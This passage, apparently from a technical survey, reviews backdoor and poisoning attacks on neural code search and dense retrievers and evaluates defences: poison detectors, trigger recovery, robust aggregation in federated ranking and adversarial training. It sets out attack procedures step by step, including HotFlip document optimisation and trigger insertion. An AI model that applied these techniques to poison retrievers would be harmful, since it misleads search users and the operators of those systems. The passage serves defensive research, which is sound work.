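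Researchers have tested both methods on code search, which is a retrieval task. In 2022, Wan, Zhang and colleagues described the first known backdoor attack on neural code search in *You See What I Want You to See*. They chose a common word, such as "file", and added a few lines of inert code to the snippets paired with queries containing it. The trained model then ranked any snippet with those lines higher whenever a query contained the word.

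Wan and colleagues measured how far the attack could lift code that normally ranked about halfway down the list. With a recurrent neural network, it rose to the top 4.4% on average. With CodeBERT, a model pretrained on large amounts of code, it reached only the top 29.1%. The attack hardly affected ordinary searches with CodeBERT. The mean reciprocal rank (MRR), which averages one divided by the position of the correct result, fell from 0.929 to 0.918. They tried spectral signatures as a defence and concluded that it was not yet effective.

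In *Backdooring Neural Code Search*, Sun, Chen and colleagues made the poison harder to see by replacing the inert lines with a short addition to a function or variable name. Their attack, BadCode, lifted planted code to the top 11.1% on average and lowered the MRR only from 0.928 to 0.923. The table shows the two detection methods' results against BadCode, as percentages of all poisoned and all clean examples.

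| Model and trigger word | Clustering: poison caught | Clustering: clean discarded | Signatures: poison caught | Signatures: clean discarded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CodeBERT, "file" | 16.6 | 27.4 | 5.3 | 7.7 |
| CodeBERT, "data" | 3.8 | 7.6 | 5.3 | 7.6 |
| CodeT5, "file" | 11.0 | 14.6 | 6.9 | 7.6 |
| CodeT5, "data" | 16.2 | 26.7 | 6.2 | 7.1 |

Discarding pairs at random would have worked better than activation clustering, since it removes equal shares of poisoned and clean data. If 1,000 of 10,000 pairs were poisoned, activation clustering at the rates in the first row would discard about 2,470 clean pairs and only 166 poisoned ones, raising the poisoned share of the remaining data from 10% to 11.3%. Clustering discarded a larger share of clean code than of poisoned code in all 16 tests that Sun and colleagues ran, including those with the more conspicuous triggers made of inert code.

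Poor settings may explain part of the failure of spectral signatures. In *Signature in Code Backdoor Detection, how far are we?*, Le, Le-Cong and colleagues (2025) varied the number of directions used for scoring, the model that supplies the vectors and the share of data discarded. In two-thirds of the attacks they tested, other settings worked better than the usual ones. In one case, with 5% of the data poisoned, the attack succeeded every time after filtering with the usual settings but only 4.3% of the time with the best ones. They had to retrain models and measure the attack's success to find the best settings, which requires knowing the trigger, and a real operator would not know it. Their models wrote descriptions of code and did not rank anything, so it is unknown whether better settings would help a retriever.

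They also found that the share of poison caught only weakly predicts how well the attack works after retraining. One likely reason is that a small amount of poison can be enough. Without a defence, every attack they tested succeeded 100% of the time with only 1% of the data poisoned. If 5% of a dataset were poisoned, a filter that caught four-fifths of the poison would still leave about 1%.

Detection rates also don't measure the loss in search quality on clean queries. The figures for code search show how much clean data an operator would discard, but not how much ranking quality would fall after retraining on the rest.

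Both methods did better in *Backdoor in the Loop* (Xu, Hua and Xiao, 2026), which applied them to queries sent to a backdoored text retriever. The trigger was the word "author", which appeared in 30 of 1,000 questions. The paper measured detection by AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen triggered query scores higher than a randomly chosen clean one, so 50% is no better than guessing. On average, the AUROC was 46.5 points from 50% for spectral signatures and 41.2 points for activation clustering, where 50 points would be perfect separation.

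These figures overstate how useful the detectors would be. A detector is rated equally well whether it scores triggered queries higher or lower than clean ones, but an operator who did not know the trigger could not tell whether high or low scores were suspicious. Questions about authors also share a topic, so some of the separation may come from the topic rather than the backdoor. When the attacker tried to hide the backdoor, the figure for spectral signatures fell from 46.5 to 29.3.

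### Comparing rankings after a change to the query

A backdoor in code search needs two ingredients: a particular word in the query and a trigger in the code. Spectral signatures and activation clustering look at only one of these at a time. Chen, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *MT4DP*, designed a method for code search that tests the combination. If a query and a close paraphrase produce very different rankings, the original wording may have activated a backdoor. The method has five steps:

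1. Take the ten most common words in the queries as suspects, because an attacker wants a trigger that many users will type.
2. For each query that contains a suspect word, retrieve the top 50 results.
3. Write two altered queries, one with a rare synonym in place of the word and one with a placeholder for a missing word.
4. Rank the same 50 results again for each altered query.
5. Combine the changes in position and in similarity score into one number, and flag the query if its number is above the average for all queries.

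For the query "Get file from data dump", a planted snippet ranked 25th. It fell to 34th with the synonym and 36th with the placeholder, and the method correctly flagged the query.

Across all queries, MT4DP raised many false alarms. In one test on CodeBERT, it caught 57 of 100 poisoned queries but also flagged 241 of 900 clean ones. Over eight tests on the same model, an average of 19.5% of the queries it flagged were poisoned, compared with about 5% for ONION, the filter that looks for out-of-place words. MT4DP labelled 75.2% of queries correctly overall, whereas a detector that called every query clean would have been right 90% of the time. Because the threshold is an average, MT4DP would also flag some queries to a retriever with no backdoor.

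The results are more useful when an operator counts the flagged queries by word. In a test where the trigger word was "file", MT4DP flagged 63 of the 100 queries containing it. The next highest count was 37, for "string". An operator could then inspect the training pairs that contain the suspect word. Chen and colleagues found triggers made of inert code by looking for repeated passages in the search results. The method failed against triggers hidden in variable names, because ordinary code also repeats names.

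MT4DP does not alter the retriever, so it does not reduce search quality on clean queries until someone acts on its warnings. It is unlikely to work against a backdoor triggered by grammatical mistakes, because such a backdoor has no common trigger word and replacing one word would leave most of the mistakes in place.

### Recovering the trigger and unlearning it

Many operators download a finished retriever and never see its training data. They can only examine and repair the model. One way is to reconstruct the trigger and train the model to ignore it. This is what EliBadCode does, a defence that Sun, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Eliminating Backdoors in Neural Code Models for Secure Code Understanding*, tested on two classification tasks and on code search. It works as follows:

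1. Start with a random string of five tokens (words or parts of words) and add it to clean code. For code search, also start with a random word in the query.
2. Use the model's gradients to replace tokens one at a time until the combination produces the backdoor's effect.
3. Remove each token in turn, and keep only those that make a clear difference.
4. Insert the recovered trigger into a fifth of a set of clean examples, keep the correct answers, and train the model a little further on the whole set.

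The search needs only 30 clean examples for code search, but the training in the last step used a clean set equal to 10% of the original training data. To save time, the search excludes tokens that could not be part of a function or variable name. For Java, this leaves 15,838 of CodeBERT's 50,265 tokens to search.

This method is harder to apply to search than to classification. A classifier has a short list of labels, so the defender can look for a trigger for each one, but in search the backdoor could depend on any word in the query. DBS, another method of recovering triggers, has to try every possible target, so it could not be used on code search.

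The table compares EliBadCode with ordinary fine-tuning on clean data, for CodeBERT models with the BadCode backdoor. In defect detection, the model classifies code as faulty or not faulty. For code search, the table gives the average position of planted code, which would be about 50% without an attack.

| Task and measure | No defence | Clean fine-tuning | EliBadCode |
|---|---|---|---|
| Defect detection: attack success | 99.5% | 98.1% | 2.0% |
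| Defect detection: accuracy | 62.9% | 63.1% | 61.9% |
| Code search: position of planted code | 10.6% | 15.8% | 25.7% |
| Code search: MRR | 0.81 | 0.81 | 0.80 |

EliBadCode almost eliminated the backdoor in the classifier. In code search, it moved the planted code a little over a third of the way back to its normal position. Clean fine-tuning had little effect on either task.

An average position also does not show how often planted code reaches the results that users see. An attacker would normally start with code that already ranks just outside the top ten. BadCode moved snippets that started in 11th place into the top ten for 78.75% of queries. The averages for EliBadCode do not show how far it would reduce that figure.

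Sun and colleagues also ran the unlearning step on three code-search models that had no backdoor, and each model's MRR stayed the same to two decimal places. This is one of the few direct measurements of how a defence against retrieval backdoors affects search quality in a clean model. It suggests that an operator could apply the step as a precaution, at least in code search.

They also tested whether the method could tell clean models from backdoored ones, and it raised no false alarms among 24 models. The two classification tasks alone had the same number of models, so this is weak evidence about retrievers. Lengthening the trigger from five tokens to ten made the repair of code search somewhat less effective, with the planted code ending up at 22.5% instead of 25.5%.

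### Repair attempts on a text retriever

Xu and colleagues tested repairs on text retrievers used for agentic search, in which a language model searches repeatedly and bases each new query on what it has read. They assumed that the attacker publishes a backdoored retriever for others to download and cannot change the victim's corpus. They built two backdoors triggered by the word "author". One replaced useful passages with irrelevant ones, and the other kept returning the same existing document, an article about Pavia Cathedral.

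They scored the final answers with F1, which reflects how many words an answer shares with the correct one. This measures retrieval only indirectly, because the language model can sometimes answer from memory or recover with a later search. The backdoor still did considerable damage. It also lowered F1 by 13.9 to 34.7 points on a set of 90 ordinary questions that happened to contain "author".

They tried three kinds of repair on a backdoored version of the E5 retriever, using 27,500 clean training pairs:

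- Clean fine-tuning trains the model further on the clean pairs, for between 5 and 30 passes through the data.
- Pruning sets the smallest 30% of eligible weights to zero and then fine-tunes the model on the same pairs.
- BPO, a method designed for image classifiers, plants a second backdoor with a known trigger and then trains the model to forget it, in the hope that the unknown backdoor will disappear too. One version links each triggered query to a different wrong document, and the other links all of them to one document.

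The table gives F1 on clean and triggered questions from two question-answering datasets. The repairs started from different backdoors, so each should be compared with the starting model listed above it.

| Retriever | HotpotQA, clean | HotpotQA, triggered | TriviaQA, clean | TriviaQA, triggered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Backdoor that hides useful passages | 53.99 | 25.62 | 72.35 | 46.71 |
| After clean fine-tuning | 55.51 | 25.46 | 70.62 | 47.50 |
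| After pruning and fine-tuning | 54.16 | 25.52 | 71.74 | 47.64 |
| Backdoor that promotes one document | 57.04 | 28.07 | 71.15 | 48.67 |
| After BPO, different documents | 53.64 | 27.54 | 70.64 | 47.72 |
| After BPO, one document | 55.96 | 25.99 | 70.99 | 47.97 |

None of the repairs worked. Triggered questions still scored between 23 and 30 points below clean ones, and no repair raised the triggered score by even one point. BPO lowered it in every case. Xu and colleagues reported each method's best result by choosing the stage of training with the highest triggered score, which an operator could not do without knowing the trigger.

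The change in search quality on clean questions ranged from a gain of 1.5 points to a loss of 3.4. The largest loss came from BPO on HotpotQA, where there was no protection to offset it.

Fine-tuning probably fails because few clean pairs contain the trigger, so few gradients push the model to change its response to it. BPO failed in a more worrying way. In a check on 512 training pairs, the model completely learned and then completely forgot the defender's own backdoor, while the attacker's backdoor survived. A defender who tested only their own trigger would have concluded that the repair had succeeded.

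The tests do not rule out better versions of these methods. The pruning defence tested here chose which weights to remove based only on their size, whereas some others remove the parts of a network that clean inputs rarely activate. BPO had to be changed to work with a retriever, and Xu and colleagues leave an effective adaptation to future work.

Recovering the trigger may be a better starting point. Xu and colleagues adapted two trigger-recovery methods to detect triggered queries. Before the attacker tried to hide the backdoor, the methods' average AUROCs were 38 and 40 points away from chance. The retriever could then be trained to ignore the recovered trigger, as EliBadCode does for code models. That could work for a single word such as "author", but a backdoor that responds to 27 kinds of grammatical mistake has no single trigger to recover.

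## Robust aggregation when many users train one ranker

Finding poisoned pairs requires access to the training data. In federated online learning to rank, which Wang and Zuccon studied, participants keep their clicks private and send only model weights to a server. The server can't inspect the clicks, but it can use robust aggregation, which replaces the plain average of the weights with a rule that discards or limits unusual contributions.

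### How the shared ranker learns

In Wang and Zuccon's simulation of ten participants, each round of training had four steps:

1. The server sends the current ranker to every participant.
2. Each participant runs five searches and clicks on some of the top ten results.
3. The participant's device adjusts its copy of the ranker to fit those clicks. It treats a click as a preference for that document over others that the user saw and skipped. Users tend to click whatever is near the top, so a preference counts for less if the ranker already strongly favoured that order.
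4. Each participant sends its new weights to the server, which averages them.

If participant $u$ sends weights $w_u$ after $N_u$ searches, the new shared ranker is

$$w_g = \frac{\sum_u N_u\, w_u}{\sum_u N_u}$$

To poison this average, the simulated attackers clicked on every irrelevant document they saw and never on the most relevant ones, so their devices learned reversed preferences. Plain averaging places no limit on attackers who alter their weights directly. With ten equally weighted participants, an attacker can move a shared weight by 1 by changing its own by 10.

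### Krum, Multi-Krum, trimmed mean and median

Wang and Zuccon tested four replacements for the average. Let $n$ be the number of participants and $m$ the number the operator assumes are malicious.

- Krum gives each participant a score, which is the sum of the distances from its weights to the $n-m-2$ closest sets of weights. The participant with the lowest score supplies the whole new ranker.
- Multi-Krum uses the same scores but averages the $n-m$ participants with the lowest ones.
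- Trimmed mean handles each weight in the model separately. It removes the $m$ largest and $m$ smallest values and averages the rest.
- Median also handles each weight separately, and takes the middle value. If $n$ is even, it averages the middle two.

Suppose five participants each send a value for a single weight, and four of them send 0.8, 1.0, 1.1 and 1.5. The table shows the result when the fifth is an attacker who sends −20, and when the fifth is an honest user with unusual needs who sends 3.6. In both cases $m=1$.

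| Rule | Attacker sends −20 | Honest user sends 3.6 |
|---|---|---|
| Mean | −3.12 | 1.60 |
| Trimmed mean | 0.97 | 1.20 |
| Median | 1.00 | 1.10 |
| Krum | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Multi-Krum | 1.10 | 1.10 |

The attacker reverses the sign of the mean but hardly affects the results of the other rules. The honest user has as little influence as the attacker under Krum and Multi-Krum, and not much more under the other two rules. No rule can be used to determine why a value is unusual from the numbers alone.

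Gradient shaping limits the gradient of one training example, whereas these rules limit one participant's update, which may summarise many searches. A malicious user with a thousand false clicks therefore still counts as one participant. However, an attacker who controls several accounts gains influence with each one, and all four rules need an honest majority. Multi-Krum also accepts or rejects each participant's update as a whole, so when an update mixes a few false clicks with many honest ones, the server either includes the false clicks or discards the honest ones too. Per-example clipping would shrink only the gradients longer than a fixed limit, which doesn't depend on what other participants send.

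### Results with 10% to 40% malicious participants

Wang and Zuccon's 2023 study was the first systematic test of robust aggregation rules in federated ranking. They used four standard datasets, ranging in size from MQ2007 (1,700 queries) to Istella-S (33,018 queries). They trained for 10,000 rounds with ten participants, of whom between one and four were malicious.

The datasets contain relevance grades but no clicks, so the experiments used three kinds of simulated honest user. The "perfect" user always clicks on the most relevant documents and never on irrelevant ones. The "navigational" user clicks on irrelevant documents 5% of the time and usually stops after finding a good document. The "informational" user clicks on 40% of the irrelevant documents and 90% of the most relevant ones, so this user's clicks are a much weaker signal of relevance.

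Krum generally helped against false clicks once at least 20% of participants were malicious. At 10%, it helped only on Istella-S. With informational users, it failed on MQ2007 at every level of attack and on MSLR-WEB10K when 40% of participants were malicious. Multi-Krum did about as well as Krum with perfect users, slightly better with navigational users, and worse with informational ones. Wang and Zuccon explain that noisy clicks make honest updates differ more from one another, which reduces the benefit of averaging the selected ones.

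Trimmed mean and median generally gave less protection from false clicks, although they did better than Krum on MQ2007. When 10% of participants were malicious, the median even lowered nDCG@10 on MSLR-WEB10K with navigational users. With four attackers among ten participants, trimmed mean removes four values from each end and averages the remaining two, which makes it identical to the median.

The order of the rules changed when attackers tailored their weights to the rule in use. In this attack, published in 2020, the attackers estimate which way honest training would move the ranker, then send weights that push it the other way but are close enough to the honest values for the rule to accept. The attack did more damage to Krum and Multi-Krum than to trimmed mean and median. Seeing the honest participants' weights made it more effective when there were one or two attackers, but three or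 four could get nearly all the information they needed from their own weights. The best rule therefore depends on the attack, which the operator doesn't know in advance.

### The loss when everyone is honest

In Wang and Zuccon's test with no attackers, Krum and median were the rules that lowered nDCG@10, but the paper's closing summary of findings lists Krum and trimmed mean. Wang's doctoral thesis, *Effective and Secure Federated Online Learning to Rank* (2024), extends the study and contains the same inconsistency.

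Both works show the loss only as curves, without giving figures. The thesis gives scores for plain averaging in a similar experiment with nine honest participants and perfect clicks: 0.513 on MQ2007, 0.439 on MSLR-WEB10K, 0.752 on Yahoo and 0.677 on Istella-S.

The measured loss also depends on $m$, the number of attackers the operator sets the rule to handle. If $m=0$, trimmed mean and Multi-Krum are the same as plain averaging and can't lower search quality. Wang and Zuccon normally set $m$ to the true number of attackers. If they did so in this test, which had no attackers, it could not have found a loss for either rule. A real operator doesn't know the true number, so they would have to set $m$ higher and accept any resulting loss.

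Wang and Zuccon attribute the loss to discarding honest updates. Krum is the extreme case, because with ten participants it uses the results of five searches in each round and discards those of the other 45. Discarding fewer may be harmless, since removing one of ten honest participants in Wang's thesis made no visible difference to nDCG@10. *Not All Edges are Equally Robust* (2025), a study of federated training of classifiers, left Krum out of its results because Krum discarded so many updates that even the clean model did not converge stably.

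The participants in these simulations were more alike than real users, because each drew queries at random from the same dataset. When users differ, an aggregation rule may repeatedly discard updates from the same ones. For example, a hospital that specialises in rare diseases could send unusual weights in every round, and if the rule always discarded them, the shared ranker would never learn from the hospital's clicks. Wang and Zuccon note that earlier work on federated learning found larger losses when participants' data differed.

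Some differences between users can also hurt plain averaging. Wang tested four kinds and found that search quality fell badly when participants preferred different documents or when each participant held documents of only one relevance grade. Quality hardly changed when participants differed in how carefully they clicked or how many searches they ran.

Gregoriadis, Kang and Pouwelse (2025) made more realistic tests possible in *A Large-Scale Web Search Dataset for Federated Online Learning to Rank* by preparing 2.6 million searches by 10,000 real users of AOL's search engine in 2006, although they had to reconstruct the lists of results. When the 100 most active users all sent updates together and the updates were combined by plain averaging, a ranker trained on each user's own searches did almost as well as one trained on searches shuffled between users. Training became unstable when updates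 arrived at the times of the real searches. They did not test attacks or robust rules, so it is unknown how much search quality would be lost by using Krum or median with real users.

### Keeping more of the honest updates

Recent methods try to avoid this loss, and researchers have tested most of them on classifiers. Fang, Nabavirazavi and colleagues (2025), in *Do We Really Need to Design New Byzantine-robust Aggregation Rules?*, keep trimmed mean and median but change their inputs. Their method, FoundationFL, finds the update farthest from the extremes, adds several copies of it, and applies the usual rule. In the example with the honest user who sent 3.6, the chosen value is 1.5. Adding two copies raises the trimmed mean from 1.20 to 1.32 and the median from 1.10 to 1.50, so both move closer to the plain average of 1.60.

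The table shows the percentage of test examples that each method misclassified when there was no attack.

| Dataset | Plain average | Trimmed mean | Median | FoundationFL with trimmed mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | 5 | 6 | 5 | 5 |
| Clothing images | 18 | 21 | 23 | 18 |
| Phone motion sensors | 5 | 7 | 7 | 5 |
| Shopping records | 17 | 21 | 23 | 17 |

Trimmed mean and median raised error by up to six points, while FoundationFL did not raise it. FoundationFL also gave more protection. When 20% of participants used an attack designed for trimmed mean, the error on shopping records was 60% with plain averaging, 47% with trimmed mean and 21% with FoundationFL.

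Parsa, Daghestani and colleagues (2025), in *Byzantine-Robust Federated Learning with Learnable Aggregation Weights*, address a different weakness of rules that remove some participants and weight the rest equally. Certain kinds of data may be scarce among the remaining participants, and equal weights don't correct this. Their server learns each participant's weight by finding the mixture of updates that would most reduce the total loss, which takes two exchanges with the participants per round. The operator still limits how many participants can have nonzero weight, so a limit below the full number excludes someone even when everyone is honest.

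Some other defences also avoid the loss. *From Data Heterogeneity to Convergence* (2026), a review of federated learning, lists a defence called DOS that left a chest X-ray classifier's AUROC unchanged at 0.70 without an attack. When 40% of participants sent noise, DOS raised the AUROC from 0.50, which is no better than guessing, to 0.67. Another defence in the review lowered clean accuracy on CIFAR-10 from 90% to 87%.

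For ranking itself, *Efficient and Robust Online Learning to Rank in Decentralized Systems* proposes RankGuard, for networks that have no server. Each user's device tests an incoming ranker on that user's own past clicks. For every past search, it calculates how much better the incoming ranker explains the clicks than the current one does. If the average improvement over $Q$ searches is $\bar X$ and its standard deviation is $s$, the incoming ranker gets the weight

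$$\alpha = \frac{1}{1+e^{-4t}}, \qquad t = \frac{\sqrt{Q}\,\bar X}{s}$$

and the current one keeps $1-\alpha$. With 100 past searches, an average improvement of a tenth of a standard deviation gives $t=1$ and $\alpha=0.98$, so the incoming ranker almost replaces the current one. An equally large worsening gives it a weight of only 0.02.

The table shows nDCG@10 on WEB30K, a larger version of MSLR-WEB10K, with perfect clicks and 20 malicious users out of 100. "Hidden shift" attackers move their weights slightly, staying within the normal spread of honest users' weights. "Reversed training" attackers send an update that points the wrong way. FLTrust is an older method that accepts a ranker only if it moves in broadly the same direction as further training on the user's own clicks.

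| Defence | False clicks | Hidden shift | Reversed training |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.089 | 0.245 | 0.219 |
| Trimmed mean | 0.333 | 0.192 | 0.228 |
| FLTrust | 0.403 | 0.400 | 0.317 |
| RankGuard | 0.404 | 0.391 | 0.392 |

Users who trained alone reached 0.326, and users who knew which rankers to reject reached 0.415. Trimmed mean was therefore barely better than training alone when attackers used false clicks, and it was worse than no defence against the hidden shift. RankGuard came within 0.024 of the 0.415 ideal in all three cases. It also took about 0.13 seconds to check a linear ranker against 1,000 past searches, compared with eight seconds for FLTrust.

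RankGuard did less well when the user's own clicks were noisy. With informational users on Istella and attackers using false clicks, it scored 0.303, while trimmed mean scored 0.418. Attackers who knew the victim's ranker and click history could also design a harmful ranker that passed RankGuard's test. Under that attack, nDCG@10 was only 0.28 after 17,500 searches across the network. Testing each incoming ranker on a random fifth of the click history raised the score above 0.4, but only after users had made about 80 to 150 searches each.

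With no attackers and perfect clicks, RankGuard scored about 0.4, close to the ideal score of 0.415 from the main test, which suggests that it loses little search quality in that setting. The experiments don't measure this loss directly because they don't compare RankGuard with plain averaging when all users are honest. They also drew every user's queries at random from one dataset, so they didn't test how well RankGuard works for users with rare interests. Such a user could reject rankers that don't suit them, but other users might reject that user's ranker for the same reason.

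## Adversarial training against planted documents

Robust aggregation protects a ranker from its own users, but an attacker can plant documents in the corpus without interfering with training. Filters and re-scoring methods such as *ProGRank* deal with planted documents at search time. Adversarial training instead changes the retriever. The developer generates documents that would fool it, labels them as irrelevant and trains the retriever on them.

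In two small tests on dense retrievers, adversarial training barely reduced ordinary search quality but also gave little protection. It worked much better on rerankers, which reorder a short list of results, but only against the attack used in training.

### How an attacker optimises a planted document

Suppose an attacker wants one document $a$ to appear for many queries. Its vector must score highly with all of them, so the attacker maximises its average score over a set of queries $Q$:

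$$\frac{1}{|Q|}\sum_{q\in Q} E_Q(q)^{\top}E_P(a) = \bar q^{\,\top} E_P(a)$$

Here $\bar q$ is the average of the query vectors. The two sides are equal because the score is a dot product, so the attacker can score a document once against $\bar q$ instead of separately against every query. In their 2025 experiments, Li and colleagues used this shortcut to cut the time to write a 50-token document from four hours to 15 minutes.

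One document cannot be close to every query, so the attacker usually writes several. The attack, called HotFlip, works as follows:

1. Sort a set of known queries into groups with similar vectors, one group for each document to be planted.
2. Start each document as a random passage of 50 tokens.
3. Pick a position at random. Use the retriever's gradient to estimate which tokens would raise the average score most if placed there, and keep the best 100.
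4. Score the document with each of the 100 candidates, and make the best replacement if it improves on the current text.
5. Repeat steps 3 and 4 up to 5,000 times.

The result is usually a jumble of unrelated words. It can still rank highly for queries the attacker has never seen, if they resemble the known ones.

The attacker may not need any queries. Li and colleagues also aimed documents at the centre of groups of ordinary passages. Against Contriever, planting documents equal to 0.01% of the corpus put at least one of them in the top 20 results for over 80% of queries on two datasets. One dataset, ArguAna, has 8,674 passages, so 0.01% is a single document.

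### Why training on clean data leaves gaps

The contrastive loss only adjusts the scores of texts that appear in training. A typical BERT-based retriever has a vocabulary of 30,522 tokens, which allows about $10^{224}$ different documents of 50 tokens, while MS MARCO supplies about 533,000 training pairs. Clean training does not ensure that strings nobody would write have vectors far from those of real queries, and HotFlip searches for such strings whose vectors are close to them.

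When a retriever scores documents by dot product, an attacker can also gain by making a planted document's vector longer, because the score grows with the vector's length as well as with how closely it points towards the query. When Li and colleagues attacked Contriever on ArguAna, the planted documents' vectors had a length of 8.51, compared with 1.69 for ordinary passages. A planted document can then outrank a passage that points exactly at the query if its cosine similarity to the query is above $1.69/8.51=0.20$. For another retriever, Dragon+, the lengths were 70.87 for planted documents and 65.65 for ordinary passages, so the planted document would need a cosine similarity above 0.93. Scoring by cosine similarity alone removes this advantage, but the attacker can still optimise the vector's direction.

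Attacks can also succeed without any optimisation. Tamber and Lin (2025), in *Illusions of Relevance*, planted one document at a time and tested it on web-search queries. With the retriever BGE-base, a string of random words with the query placed once in front reached the top five 9.5% of the time. With three copies of the query, the rate rose to 74.6%, and it was 73.4% for the larger BGE-large. One likely reason is that documents that repeat the query's words are usually relevant in clean training data, so training includes few counterexamples.

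Tamber and Lin also copied the best result for a query and added a random sentence at the start. The altered copy reached the top five between 33% and 66% of the time across five retrievers. Most of its text is relevant, so it is hard for a retriever to reject it without also rejecting good documents.

### How vulnerable current retrievers are

In 2026, Li and colleagues ran HotFlip against eight retrievers, six of them built on large language models. They assumed the attacker had the model's weights and faced no defence. The table shows the percentage of unseen queries with at least one planted document in the top 20. The last column gives the mean nDCG@10 on 13 BEIR datasets without an attack.

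| Retriever | Natural Questions, 50 planted | MS MARCO, 50 planted | HotpotQA, 10 planted | HotpotQA, 50 planted | Clean nDCG@10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Contriever | 94.8 | 89.3 | 94.4 | 99.5 | 0.473 |
| BGE-M3 | 21.2 | 6.1 | 22.7 | 55.0 | 0.503 |
| Linq | 14.8 | 0.7 | 15.6 | 43.8 | 0.622 |
| ReasonEmbed | 11.9 | 10.1 | 8.7 | 24.1 | 0.483 |
| DIVER | 20.7 | 8.4 | 3.7 | 13.5 | 0.535 |
| Qwen3-Embedding | 5.2 | 0.3 | 0.8 | 11.0 | 0.649 |
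| ReasonIR | 3.8 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.7 | 0.527 |
| GTE | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.628 |

The first two retrievers, both older encoder models, were generally the most vulnerable, but the newer ones varied widely. Linq and GTE are about the same size and rank ordinary documents about equally well, yet on HotpotQA the attack succeeded on 43.8% of queries against Linq and none against GTE. Resistance to this attack therefore does not require poor search quality. The comparison does not isolate the cause of the difference, because the models also differ in their training data.

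Larger models within one family tended to be safer. On HotpotQA, attack success fell from 25.1% for the Qwen3 retriever with 0.6 billion parameters to 11.0% for the one with eight billion. But on Natural Questions, the middle-sized model was slightly safer than the largest.

Planted documents optimised for one retriever rarely work on another. Li and colleagues tested the 50 documents optimised for each model on all the other models. The success rate was below 1% for every pair of models on all three datasets, even when the target was Contriever. An attacker who does not know which retriever a system uses would therefore gain little from using documents made for a different one.

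A more determined attacker could train an imitation of the target and optimise documents against the imitation. Li and colleagues did not test this because convincing imitations of such large models are expensive to train. But many operators use publicly available retrievers, whose weights an attacker can download, and the text insertions that Tamber and Lin tested don't require the weights.

### One round of adversarial training

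The developer starts with a trained retriever and a set of queries with known relevant documents. One round has these steps:

1. Generate misleading documents that score highly with the current retriever.
2. Add each one to the training data as a negative for the query it targets.
3. Fine-tune the retriever with the usual loss, so that it learns to score the relevant document above the misleading one.
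4. Attack the fine-tuned retriever again, and measure how often planted documents reach the top results.
5. Measure nDCG@10 on ordinary queries, and compare it with a retriever that had the same extra training without the misleading documents.

A misleading document acts as a very hard negative. In the earlier contrastive loss example, the relevant passage scored 3 and two negatives scored 1 and 0, which gave the relevant passage a share of 0.84. Adding a misleading document that also scores 3 reduces that share to 0.46. The upward pull on the relevant passage grows from 0.16 to 0.54, and about 84% of the matching downward push falls on the misleading document.

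The comparison in step 5 matters because extra training can change search quality by itself.

### A test with 7,000 training pairs

Adversarial training needs many misleading documents, and HotFlip is slow. Li, Lupart and colleagues (2025), in *Unsupervised Corpus Poisoning Attacks in Continuous Space for Dense Retrieval*, developed a faster method that does not need to know any queries. It encodes a genuine document as one vector per token, and a small network alters those vectors. A second model turns the altered vectors back into words. The method minimises

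$$L_{\text{attack}} = L_{\text{MSE}} - \min(L_{\text{CE}}, 5)$$

The first term measures how far the altered vectors are from the originals, and the second measures how much the words differ. The limit of 5 prevents the method from making the words more different at the expense of vector similarity. The resulting document makes little sense, but the retriever represents it much like the genuine one.

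At the reported average speeds, generating 7,000 documents one at a time would take about 230 hours with this method and 870 with HotFlip.

Researchers tried adversarial training with 7,000 query-document pairs from MS MARCO. They generated one misleading document from each relevant one, used it as a negative, and fine-tuned the dense retriever SimLM with in-batch negatives. They then tested it with a "top-1 attack", in which the attacker plants an imitation of the top result for a query. Attack success fell on all six test datasets, by an average of 7.9% in relative terms. Average nDCG@10 rose by 0.002.

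The benefit is small, with no measured loss in search quality. On Natural Questions, the attack originally succeeded 41.7% of the time, so a relative fall of 7.9% would lower its success rate to about 38.4%.

The "top-1 attack" is named after the document it imitates. It succeeds if the planted document outranks the lowest-scoring relevant document, even if it does not reach first place. On TREC DL 19, one of the datasets, each query has about 95 relevant documents, so an attack can succeed with a planted document far down the list. Before adversarial training, the attack succeeded for 98.4% of queries, but the planted document reached the top ten for only 43.4%. Li, Lupart and colleagues do not report how adversarial training changed the top-ten figure, which would matter more to users than the success rate.

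They call the experiment preliminary. They did not report results for a retriever trained on the same 7,000 pairs without the misleading documents, so the slight rise in nDCG@10 may come from the additional training alone. A larger set of misleading documents might give more protection.

### Training against false rewrites

In *RAGuard*, Kumar, Nielson and colleagues (2026) trained a retriever against a different kind of planted document, fluent passages containing false information. They used a language model to rewrite genuine passages in three ways. Fabrications add invented statements, contradictions reverse key facts, and reasoning poisons add misleading logical steps.

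Each training example was a triple of a query, its genuine passage $d^+$ and a negative passage $d^-$. In 30% of the triples, the negative was a false rewrite of the genuine passage, with the three kinds in equal numbers. In the rest, it was a random clean passage. They fine-tuned a small sentence encoder, MiniLM, with the loss

$$L = \max\left(0,\; s(q,d^-) - s(q,d^+) + 0.2\right)$$

where $s$ is cosine similarity. The loss reaches zero once the genuine passage leads by at least 0.2. If the genuine passage scores 0.70 and the rewrite 0.65, for example, the loss is 0.15 and training widens the gap.

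The comparison model was the same encoder fine-tuned on clean triples only. On clean Natural Questions data, adversarial training raised recall at 5 from 0.282 to 0.301 and left the mean reciprocal rank almost unchanged, at 0.201 compared with 0.200. On NFCorpus, a medical collection, recall fell from 0.019 to 0.018, but both retrievers did so badly that the difference means little.

The protection was less convincing. Kumar and colleagues counted an attack as successful if a planted passage both ranked above the genuine one and misled the language model that wrote the answer. They included only queries for which the system had retrieved a planted passage.

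| Share of data poisoned | Queries counted | Attack success, clean training | Attack success, adversarial training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 33 | 6.1% | 9.1% |
| 10% | 69 | 10.1% | 7.2% |
| 20% | 139 | 2.9% | 6.5% |
| 30% | 190 | 5.3% | 6.8% |

According to the paper's abstract, adversarial training reduces attack success, but it did so at only one of the four levels. The numbers are too small to establish a change in either direction. At 5%, the difference is between two successful attacks and three. On NFCorpus, with 2,481 queries, the rates were almost identical, at 0.8% and 0.7%.

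Kumar and colleagues warn that the retriever may have partly memorised which passages answer the training queries and could be less reliable on new ones. Their Natural Questions dataset had 1,000 examples and they measured recall on 1,000 queries, so the training and test queries may be largely the same. The gain in recall is therefore weak evidence that adversarial training improves search.

Another reason to expect memorisation is that a passage naming the wrong chief executive of a company is just as relevant to a question about its chief executive as a passage naming the right one. To rank the true passage higher, the retriever must have learned the answer or detect some clue in the style of the rewrites. Learning the answers to training questions would not help with other questions, and a different attacker might not leave the same clues.

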